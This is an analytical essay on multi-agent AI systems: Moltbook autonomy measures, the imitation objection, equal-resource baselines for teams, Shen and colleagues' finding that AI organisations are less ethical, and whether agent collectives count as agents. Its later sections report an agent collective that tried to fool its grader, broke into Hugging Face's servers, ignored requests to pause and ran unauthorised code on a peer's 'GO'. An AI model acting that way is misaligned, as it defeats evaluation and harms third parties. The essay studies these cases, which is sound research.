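An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.44. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

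Li then traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, to their origins. None started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design, and one had mixed origins.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes on schedule and each time decides to post with probability q, independently of what it did before. The CoV of its intervals is then

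$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-q}$$

If an agent posts on half of its visits, the CoV is 0.71, and if it posts on one visit in ten, the CoV is 0.95. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posts only when it finds something to write about will therefore look ambiguous even if no human intervenes. This simple model never gives a CoV above 1, so it casts less doubt on Li's figure for human influence, though an unreliable home computer could raise an agent's CoV above 1.

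Li checked the classification against two other possible signs of human control, promotional content and the profiles of the agents' owners, and found that neither was related to timing. Li concludes that these capture separate dimensions of human influence. They may, but timing could also be unrelated to the other two because it is a poor measure of human control.

The main support comes from the security breach, which forced the site offline for 44 hours. When it returned, every agent needed new login details. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, evidently because people who were actively steering their agents noticed first. But no agent could return until its owner had logged it in again, so posting early shows only that the owner was attentive, and the owner may or may not have been writing the posts.

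### What was left without the humans

Li also found that the agents interacted little with one another. About 94% of comments replied to a post, and only about 6% to another comment. Agents returned one another's attention 23 times less often than people on human networks do. Four accounts, apparently run as a bot farm, produced 32% of all comments until the site stepped in. The character of a post faded quickly in the replies. After one reply, about 38% of it remained in threads that autonomous agents had started and about 30% in threads that people had seeded (half-lives of 0.72 and 0.58 replies).

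Other studies differ on how much the agents' activity resembles a society. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports many of the statistical regularities of human communities, but such regularities can arise easily. For example, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes, and a few bots or a rule that shows popular posts first could produce that kind of concentration. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no humans in the loop, but the exposed database makes that view untenable. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site was "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior" or had a social life unlike ours.

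*Form Without Function* (2026) is the most useful of these studies on the question of imitation because it looks for sources of behaviour other than the owner and the group. Moltbook changed its instructions to agents several times. Strict limits altered posting, commenting and upvoting overnight, so the study attributes those habits to the instructions. The agents' flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities did not change, and the study attributes these to the underlying models. Agents hardly ever argued, and votes carried little information. The study attributes these weaknesses more to the instructions than to the models' abilities, so a better-designed site might produce better results.

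### The case for imitation

Li argues that people scripted the activity on Moltbook. The imitation objection would apply even if the agents had written every post autonomously.

Much of a language model's training text, such as constitutions, council minutes, crime reports and histories of new religions, describes how people live together. In a world with a town hall and a voting tool, the most natural continuation is a debate about a proposal. Ten copies of one model have learned the same material, so their contributions will fit together even if each responds little to what the others write. An observer who sees a working council may wrongly credit the group with inventing it.

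Models have also been trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that become conscious, find religion or turn on their makers, and an agent on a forum for AIs can imitate those stories. Mira could have done so too when it cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the mixed world and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI calls the episode a milestone, but it also resembles the ending of a science fiction novel. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents on Moltbook drifted from their assigned roles towards the general behaviour in their training data.

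If the objection is right, these societies are weak examples of emergence. Continuing a story as a person would is exactly what text prediction rewards, and a single instance could probably write the minutes of the whole council by itself. In its pure form, the objection makes a precise claim about an agent's action a, its setting s and the messages and traces m that it receives from others:

$$P(a \mid s, m) = P(a \mid s)$$

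Once the setting is known, what the others did makes no difference.

Agents obviously respond to one another. A more plausible claim about imitation is that they respond as the script requires, for example by retaliating when threatened or seconding a proposal. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) accepts part of this, describing language-model agents as "already compressed socio-cognitive systems", but argues that their most interesting behaviour arises only when they interact over time in a shared environment.

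Settlers in a new country also bring their laws and churches with them. Their memories explain which institutions they try first much better than which ones last or who ends up running them. Likewise, recall easily explains why the Claude agents wrote a constitution, but less obviously why they added articles on taxing inaction and on accountability for wagers, which look like responses to something that had happened in their town.

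If a society's behaviour is recalled from training data, a developer can discover most of it with little compute by asking one agent what it would do in such a town. The developer has to run the simulation to discover behaviour that depends on the course of events.

### Checks that could settle it

One way to reduce imitation is to use a setting that nobody has written about. For example, a communal workshop would be a terrible idea in a world where any tool breaks once two agents have touched it. Agents that set one up anyway and keep losing their tools are following human precedent, while agents that arrive at an arrangement with no human model have learned it from the world. Of the three cases, SwarmWorld comes closest to this, since its simulator tests each machine under the simulated world's rules and unfamiliar disturbances, but this tests the machines more than the social roles. Emergence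 World gave its agents a town hall and Moltbook gave them a copy of Reddit, both of which are familiar from human writing.

Another check is to change what agents receive from one another. Researchers can remove the messages, but an agent with nothing to read may behave differently for that reason alone. It is better to scramble them, for example by giving each agent in the Claude town real messages from a different run of the same town, which would match in style and quantity but have no connection to local events. If the town still passed 32 articles, the exchange of messages would explain little of that result. SwarmWorld used a form of removal by including isolated agents with no access to the others' work. It also varied the cultural mechanisms available to its societies. These mechanisms made collaboration more common, but whether they improved the results depended on the outcome and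 the time allowed. Akkil and colleagues report no test of this kind, and outsiders could not run one on Moltbook.

Repeated runs help separate the model's influence from chance events. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their worlds several times and found that its general character stayed the same, though the numbers varied. They present this as a sign that the results are reliable. It also suggests that the model in each town largely determined how the town turned out, which fits the imitation objection. It doesn't prove the objection, because interaction can also produce the same outcome every time, as when all 40 Llama 3 populations settled on M in the naming game. Moltbook ran only once, and the closest thing to a second run was its restart after the breach.

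A single-agent control shows what one instance does in the same setting. SwarmWorld's isolated search is such a control, and it gave the most informative result of the three cases. Lone agents could match the group's best single machine but not its range of machines. Emergence World badly needs a control like this. The company could put one live Gemini agent in a town with nine scripted agents and see whether it still burns down buildings when nobody provokes it. For Moltbook, a researcher could ask a thousand separate instances to write a first post for a forum of AIs and count how many invent a religion.

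Finally, researchers can use logs to identify human input. Emergence World's best feature is that it records every action, vote and message with its context. Its agents also read live news and search the internet, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long-term behaviour hard to trace to any one cause inside the world, though they can switch these feeds off. Moltbook had no reliable record of who was behind a post, so Li had to infer this from the timing of posts. A record of whether each post followed a scheduled wake-up or a message from the owner would have let Li answer most of the question directly.

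## Whether a team does more than one agent with the same resources

In SwarmWorld, the best machine built by isolated agents was as good as the best one built by a society of agents. Repeated attempts can also explain much of what groups achieve on other tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time. If ten copies try it independently, and a reliable checker, such as a program that tests each answer, picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the copies succeed in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of cases. A team of ten that discussed the task and succeeded 85% of the time would do far better than a single agent but slightly worse than the ten copies working separately.

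Without a checker, a team can choose its most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. If every wrong answer is different, two correct answers are enough to win, and ten copies produce at least two 62% of the time. But if the model always makes the same mistake when it fails, the correct answer needs a majority, which it gets less than 1% of the time.

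The calculation also assumes that each attempt at this task has a one-in-five chance of success. If a model averages 20% on a test because it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten copies of it will also score 20%.

### What a team has to beat

A claim that a group has an ability its members lack should survive three comparisons. One is with the group's best member, since a mixed team may owe its success to one strong model. Another is with isolated copies whose answers go to a vote or a checker. The last is with one agent that gets the group's whole budget and can use it to think longer, check its work or start again. The group's gain is its score minus the best of these:

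$$G = S_{\text{group}} - \max(S_{\text{best member}},\; S_{\text{copies}},\; S_{\text{one agent, whole budget}})$$

The isolated copies and the single agent must have the same total resources as the group, which makes them equal-resource baselines. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) adopts this standard and also counts the team's messages toward its total. A message of m tokens uses about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If each of ten agents sends every other agent a separate message of 500 tokens, one round of discussion uses about 90,000 tokens that a single agent could have used on the problem.

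Whether a team does more than a single agent can depend on which resource is held equal. In a pilot test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. When several agents read the same instructions, the number of tokens read multiplies. Matching total tokens therefore mostly penalises a team for duplicated prompts, while matching only written tokens ignores the repeated reading. A team may also be worth the extra resources if it finishes sooner, but that gain in speed doesn't show that it does more with the same resources.

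### Five ways to organise the same models

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (a different team from the one behind the society-of-thought study). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without a vote or a check.
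- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk to one another.

All the systems had the same prompts and tools, and about the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average. The table shows how much the teams' scores differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

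| Task | Single agent's score | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
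| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

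In the financial result, coordination accounts for about eight points of the centralised team's 28-point gain over a single agent. The team scored 63% and the single agent 35%, but independent agents scored about 55% without communicating. Most of the gain therefore came from having several agents work on the problem. Even the independent agents are a weak baseline, because they had no vote or checker.

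The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Kim and colleagues report that centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens, which makes their losses look worse and their gains less convincing.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. It would be easy to conclude that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. But the figures are estimates of extra computational work due to failures between agents. The ratio of failed tasks is much smaller:

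$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} \approx 1.18$$

Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 18% more often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The amplification figure did not significantly predict a system's score once the analysis controlled for the other measures of coordination.

Agents forgot or omitted earlier information in roughly 16–25% of cases at baseline, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. In hybrid teams, misunderstandings and conflicting assignments appeared as a new problem in 12.4% of cases. Checking one another's work seems to help, but adding channels of communication also introduces new kinds of error.

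Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for one agent. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 29.6% alone, 34.1% in a small team, 34.8% in a medium one and 31.5% in a large one, while token use kept rising. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

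### A rule of thumb and its first outside test

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They calculated this threshold from two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true figure could be quite different. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further comparisons. But each comparison used only 20 tasks and matched the single agent against the best of four team designs, which favored the teams.

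Yang and Shi tested the rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and limited the tokens each team could write. The team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as many tokens.

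But the team had a serious handicap. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi acknowledge the problem and built a fix, but did not run the full experiment with it. In one case, changing the model that played the customer turned a tie into a 10-point advantage for the team. The results are good evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

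### Why one agent often wins

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Suppose one agent has all the information about a problem, X, and sends a message, M, to a second agent, which uses only that message to produce an answer, A. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality,

$$I(X;A) \le I(X;M)$$

When one agent answers using only another agent's message, it cannot recover details about the problem that the message leaves out, whereas a single agent would still have them in its context. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents did as well as or better than teams on questions that required combining several facts.

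The argument assumes that one agent can hold all the information and use it well. Agents often fail to do so when the material is very long. The argument also does not apply when the information starts out in different places, as it did for OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Other results from 2026 mostly show no advantage for teams either. *PACE* (2026) pooled 516 team configurations from nine studies and found that they scored 0.026 below the studies' own baselines on average, though 180 of them came from one study with unusually poor results. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both scored 0.739 on a test of household tasks, even though the team had two to three times as much computation. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined 14 workflows that AI systems had designed automatically. Seven did little more than draw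 several answers from a model, and four of those did worse than ordinary self-consistency.

### When teams come out ahead

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of agents running a model called Sol outperformed a single agent on ProgramBench, a programming test. But the teams issued at least twice as many commands, cost more and took longer, so the result does not show that a team does better with the same resources.

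*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) makes a stronger case for teams. It compares three uses of a large budget: many isolated agents, one big team, and several smaller teams that work separately. The smaller teams did best, and their advantage over isolated agents grew with the budget.

Some simple statistics show how this can happen. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is expected to score

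$$\mu + e_N\,\sigma$$

where e_N is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Suppose a single agent averages 40 points, a team of ten averages 55 and a team of 100 averages 60, all with a standard deviation of 10. With a budget of 100 agents, the best isolated agent scores about 65, the best of ten small teams about 70, and the one big team 60. With 1,000 agents, the best isolated agent scores about 72 and the best of 100 small teams about 80. The small teams' lead grows because each further increase in the number of attempts adds less, while the benefit of teamwork stays the same. If a team of ten averaged only 45, though, isolated agents would win at both budgets.

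The small teams communicated through a simple forum, which makes them a useful comparison with OpenAI's agents. If even a basic forum can raise the quality of an attempt, Wijk and colleagues' judgement that the July group went beyond what a single agent could do is more plausible. But the experiment used a verifier to pick the best result, whereas the July group had no access to its grader. The evidence for large teams is also thin, with one to five runs for each team size above ten.

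### A developer's own figures

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, but the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

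Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% improvement comes from a different test, so the 80% figure cannot be applied to it directly, but it suggests that a single agent with the same token budget could have closed much of the gap. Anthropic does not report that comparison.

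The difference was much smaller than 90% on BrowseComp with a later model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent scored 83.73% and a team 86.57%, a lead of under three points that may still matter to users. The company corrected both scores after finding that agents had reached some answers in unintended ways. It reran the affected questions for the team, but for the single agent it marked three more answers wrong without rerunning those questions, which lowered its score by at most a quarter of a point.

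### Values can change along with ability

A team can differ from its members in how it pursues a task as well as in how well it performs. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with individual agents on 12 tasks where business goals conflict with ethics.

In ten tasks, which were based on actions by US regulators, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that poorer and minority customers, who often refinance or pay late fees, bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other selected hospital patients for sepsis treatment, which cost eight times as much as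 discharging them.

For the consultancy, a language model scored each proposal's business value and its adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, the researchers measured business results by views or costs, and harm by the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
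|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In the published example from the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed clearer fees and financial education. An organisation of agents recommended looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

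Refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the Opus 4.1 consultancy. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also scored the organisations lower, at an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents, across 74 proposals. But the gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and the researchers found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send its colleagues correctly formatted emails.

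### Everyone's responsibility

Shen and colleagues think that dividing the work caused much of the problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those responsible only for financial projections or web searches did their part without considering the whole plan. Some ignored their colleagues' warnings and then left them out of later emails. In the news task, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. Psychologists call this kind of failure diffusion of responsibility, where each member assumes someone else will deal with the problem.

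The explanation fits the transcripts, but researchers could test it more directly by repeating the ethical constraints in every sub-task and seeing whether the gap closed. They could also give a lone agent only the financial projections. If it too ignored the ethics, the behaviour would already be present in a single instance, and the organisation would only bring it out by hiding the rest of the problem from the agent. That would resemble the naming game, where individual agents showed a bias only after they had acquired a certain history.

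The study also lacks an equal-resource baseline. An organisation generates and improves many ideas, which gives it more chances to find a profitable but harmful one. A useful comparison would give isolated agents the same budget, have them write as many proposals as the organisation did, and select the most profitable. If that proposal were just as unethical, the cause would be the search for profit, and the organisation would matter less. Separate safety tests for teams would make sense either way, because testing one agent on the whole task would have missed the problem.

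### Do groups have a general intelligence?

A team that beats every baseline on financial analysis may still fail at planning. In a 2010 study of human groups, Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether some groups are better in general. They gave small groups a range of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single number for each group, the collective-intelligence factor or c, captured much of this pattern. In a simple version of the model, group g's score on task t is

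$$x_{gt} = \lambda_t\, c_g + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

where λ_t is how strongly the task depends on the factor and ε_gt is everything else. Researchers measure intelligence in individuals in much the same way.

*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports that c was not strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. The survey *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) reports that c was more closely linked to how sociable the members were.

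Other psychologists disagreed. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 22 studies. They again found support for the factor, and found that how groups collaborated mattered more than individual skill.

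Groups of language models could help settle the dispute, because researchers can give every group identical members, which is impossible with people. Any lasting difference between such groups would have to come from their organisation. But a convincing test would need many groups and many kinds of tasks, and no one seems to have published such a test.

The closest attempts measure something narrower. *Superminds Test* (2026) follows Woolley's approach and gives a society of agents structured tasks, instead of judging it by its social activity. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) put 100 agents on a simulated social network and gave them problems with known answers. In one problem, every agent knew the same eight facts in favour of the worse of two candidates, but the facts in favour of the better one were spread among them, so they had to share what they knew. On the numerical problems,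 the measure of collective intelligence could not distinguish between differently composed groups, because agents barely changed their estimates after discussion. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) looked for a general factor across tests of individual models rather than groups.

Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of team designs was very stable across tasks, which would fit a general factor in group ability. But this is hard to reconcile with their scores for individual tasks. The centralised design was the best team for financial analysis, yet it did 19% worse than a single agent on command-line work. For these teams, the fit between design and task seems to have mattered more than any general ability of the group.

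## When a group of agents counts as an agent itself

Calling a group of agents an agent means that the group holds goals and acts on them as one. This is a stronger claim than saying that the group performs well, since a team can beat every baseline without being an agent. The distinction affects where to look for problems. If OpenAI's July collective was an agent, testing its members one at a time could miss its goals, but if it was a crowd of agents with similar aims, the members are the right thing to study.

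*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats a group's capabilities and its goals as separate dangers. A dangerous capability can arise when a group overcomes a limit that makes each member safe on its own, such as a narrow field of use or a lack of long-term memory. The July message board overcame the memory limit by keeping an agent's notes after the agent had stopped. A goal that belongs to the group is harder to identify. The report calls the whole subject "necessarily quite speculative" and draws its lessons from simpler cases, such as termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central control. It suggests that advanced AI agents might form a higher-level agent more easily because they can readily share information, replicate and update their behaviour. As of February 2025, it identified no case of AI agents doing so.

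The July collective is now an obvious candidate, but the main criteria for agency ask for different things.

### Does a goal predict the group?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a lenient test, under which we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its code.

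Describing a group as an agent has to be weighed against describing its members individually. "The collective wants to fool the grader" is a short description, yet it predicts most of what the agents did on the board on 9 and 10 July and how they reacted when a new route to the grader seemed to open. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of agents taking part in the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers.

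A description of the members can be almost as short, however. "Each agent wants a way past the grader and follows whichever lead on the board looks best" predicts the same rush. It also leaves room for behaviour that the group-level sentence gets wrong. OpenAI reports that one agent's programs flooded a queue that others were using, and that it ignored their requests to pause. Some agents read the board and refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. (One of those that refused wrote "We won't", apparently meaning only itself, so the agents' frequent use of "we" says little about whether they identified with a group.)

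Which description is more useful depends on who is predicting. Hugging Face's security staff saw only the intrusions, and could sensibly have treated the attackers as one adversary looking for data and logins. To predict which agents would volunteer for a risky experiment, someone at OpenAI would have needed to know each agent's budget and beliefs. Dennett's test can therefore support both answers about the same group, so it is a poor way to settle whether the group is an agent.

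### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random guessing does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

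Here π is the system's actual behaviour, U is its suspected goal, and D is a decision. Pa_D is what the system can observe when it decides, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a set of model behaviours that achieve U to different degrees, from very badly to perfectly, and are otherwise as random as possible. The formula picks the model behaviour that best predicts π.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability, using natural logarithms, is

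$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

A coin toss would score ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would have an MEG of 0, as would any system whose choices cannot affect the goal.

The formula adds up decisions, so a group can score high just because it has many members. Imagine 1,200 mice in separate boxes, each going towards its own cheese 80% of the time. If we treat them as one system whose goal is the total amount of cheese, its MEG is about 230, even though the mice never interact.

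A better approach is to ask how much the group's goal adds to the members' own goals:

$$\Delta = \text{MEG}_{\text{group goal}} - \text{MEG}_{\text{members' own goals}}$$

For the separate mice this difference is zero. It can be positive only where the two kinds of goal would lead to different actions, for example when an agent has to ruin its own task to help the rest. If 8 out of 10 agents agree to do so, the group's goal scores 0.19 per decision. But the theory that the agents want to fail gets the same score, because MEG treats reliably defeating a goal as just as goal-directed as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives worse-than-random performance a negative score. In that version the agents' own success scores −0.19 and the group's goal still scores 0.19.

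Even a large Δ would not establish that the group is an agent, because ten altruists who each care about the others would produce the same figures. The measure can help identify which goal the behaviour serves, but not whether the group or its members hold that goal.

In principle, researchers could estimate these scores from the July transcripts, since an average over recorded runs can approximate the expectation in the formula. But they would have to list each agent's options at each step and work out how each option would have affected the group, which would be very hard in a setting this open.

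### Would the group act differently if the world did?

A system can also serve a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. MEG would give the rock a perfect score if we modelled it as "choosing" its size from ten possibilities. To exclude such cases, the paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock does not, because it would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

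Their own example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. It moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The chances for left and right then swap. A mouse that switches to the left was going right to get the cheese, while a mouse that keeps going right was not.

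The July collective redirected its effort several times when prospects changed. The failed reset experiment is the most interesting case, because one agent lost its run and other agents changed their behaviour.

Still, each of those agents only had to read a warning and act on it. When drivers hear that a bridge has closed, they take another road and traffic across the city adapts within minutes, but nobody concludes that the traffic itself has goals. Meeting the causal definition shows that something in the system responds to reasons, but when the parts are already agents, the whole may look responsive only because they are.

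Whether a group counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when the system includes the process that created it. They say much the same about most models trained by reinforcement learning, because a finished model generally needs retraining to change its policy. Language-model agents are harder to classify because they can read about changed circumstances in their contexts and respond without changes to their weights. But if OpenAI is right that the habit of collaborating came from training, some of the purpose people see in the group may belong to the training process.

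### How a group makes up its mind

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a more demanding standard. They require a group agent to have beliefs about the world, goals, and the ability to act on both, and to keep its attitudes reasonably consistent. A group's attitudes can be inconsistent even when each member's are perfectly consistent.

Suppose three agents are deciding whether to forge their transcripts. The plan makes sense only if the grader reads transcripts (p) and agents can alter them (q).

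| Agent | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". The group should start forging if it votes on the reasons, but not if it votes on the plan.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, counts all members equally, and decides each proposition in the same way from the members' views on that proposition alone. A group has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it could vote only on p and q and deduce the rest. The three agents would then accept "p and q" as a group, although two of them reject it. List and Pettit see this as a reason to take group agents seriously, because a group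 can hold a view that we could not find by asking its members the same question.

The July collective had no procedure of this kind. Its members could HOLD or VETO, which settled some clashes over files and plans but not what the group believed. Silence counted as consent, so a decision depended on who happened to be reading the board. The belief that the grader read transcripts spread from note to note without any agent asking the others to decide whether to accept it. When agents disagreed, for instance about what caused the resets, each could keep acting on its own theory.

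Some smaller teams came closer to being a group agent. The team with a single authorised writer had a shared plan and fixed roles, and it found a stand-in when the writer went silent. OpenAI also describes agents waiting for a "GO" after a coordinator asked the swarm to hold while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face. If any group in the incident was an agent, it was more likely a team like these, for a few hours, than all 1,200 agents for five days. However, Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

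### One mind, a tribe or a firm

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm of agents to a colony of bees. He says bees work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

The comparison fits the way the agents divided up work without central direction. But natural selection has favoured bee colonies whose workers serve the colony, because most workers never reproduce and their genes survive only if the colony does. Nothing had selected the July collective over rival collectives. Its members had separate tasks, and OpenAI meant them to work alone. They were copies of each other, which makes them more alike than any two sister bees, but that is a different way for a group to be a single mind, and it has its own problems.

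Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks "swarm" is the wrong word. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, whereas members of a tribe draw on common knowledge, imitate their peers, emulate those with prestige and continue past practices. Some of the evidence fits the description of a tribe well. The mailboxes spread by imitation, and a later group of agents found the practice of signing messages on the board and adopted it.

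Morris adds that swarms are vulnerable because a few compromised members can mislead the rest. The July agents had this weakness too. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

Morris also writes that these behaviours emerged spontaneously. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* disputes this, citing interviews in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described the company's training for teamwork. This weakens the parallel with human evolution but not the description of what the agents did. In any case, a tribe is made up of many minds, and it can have norms, rituals and a reputation without pursuing any goal as a group.

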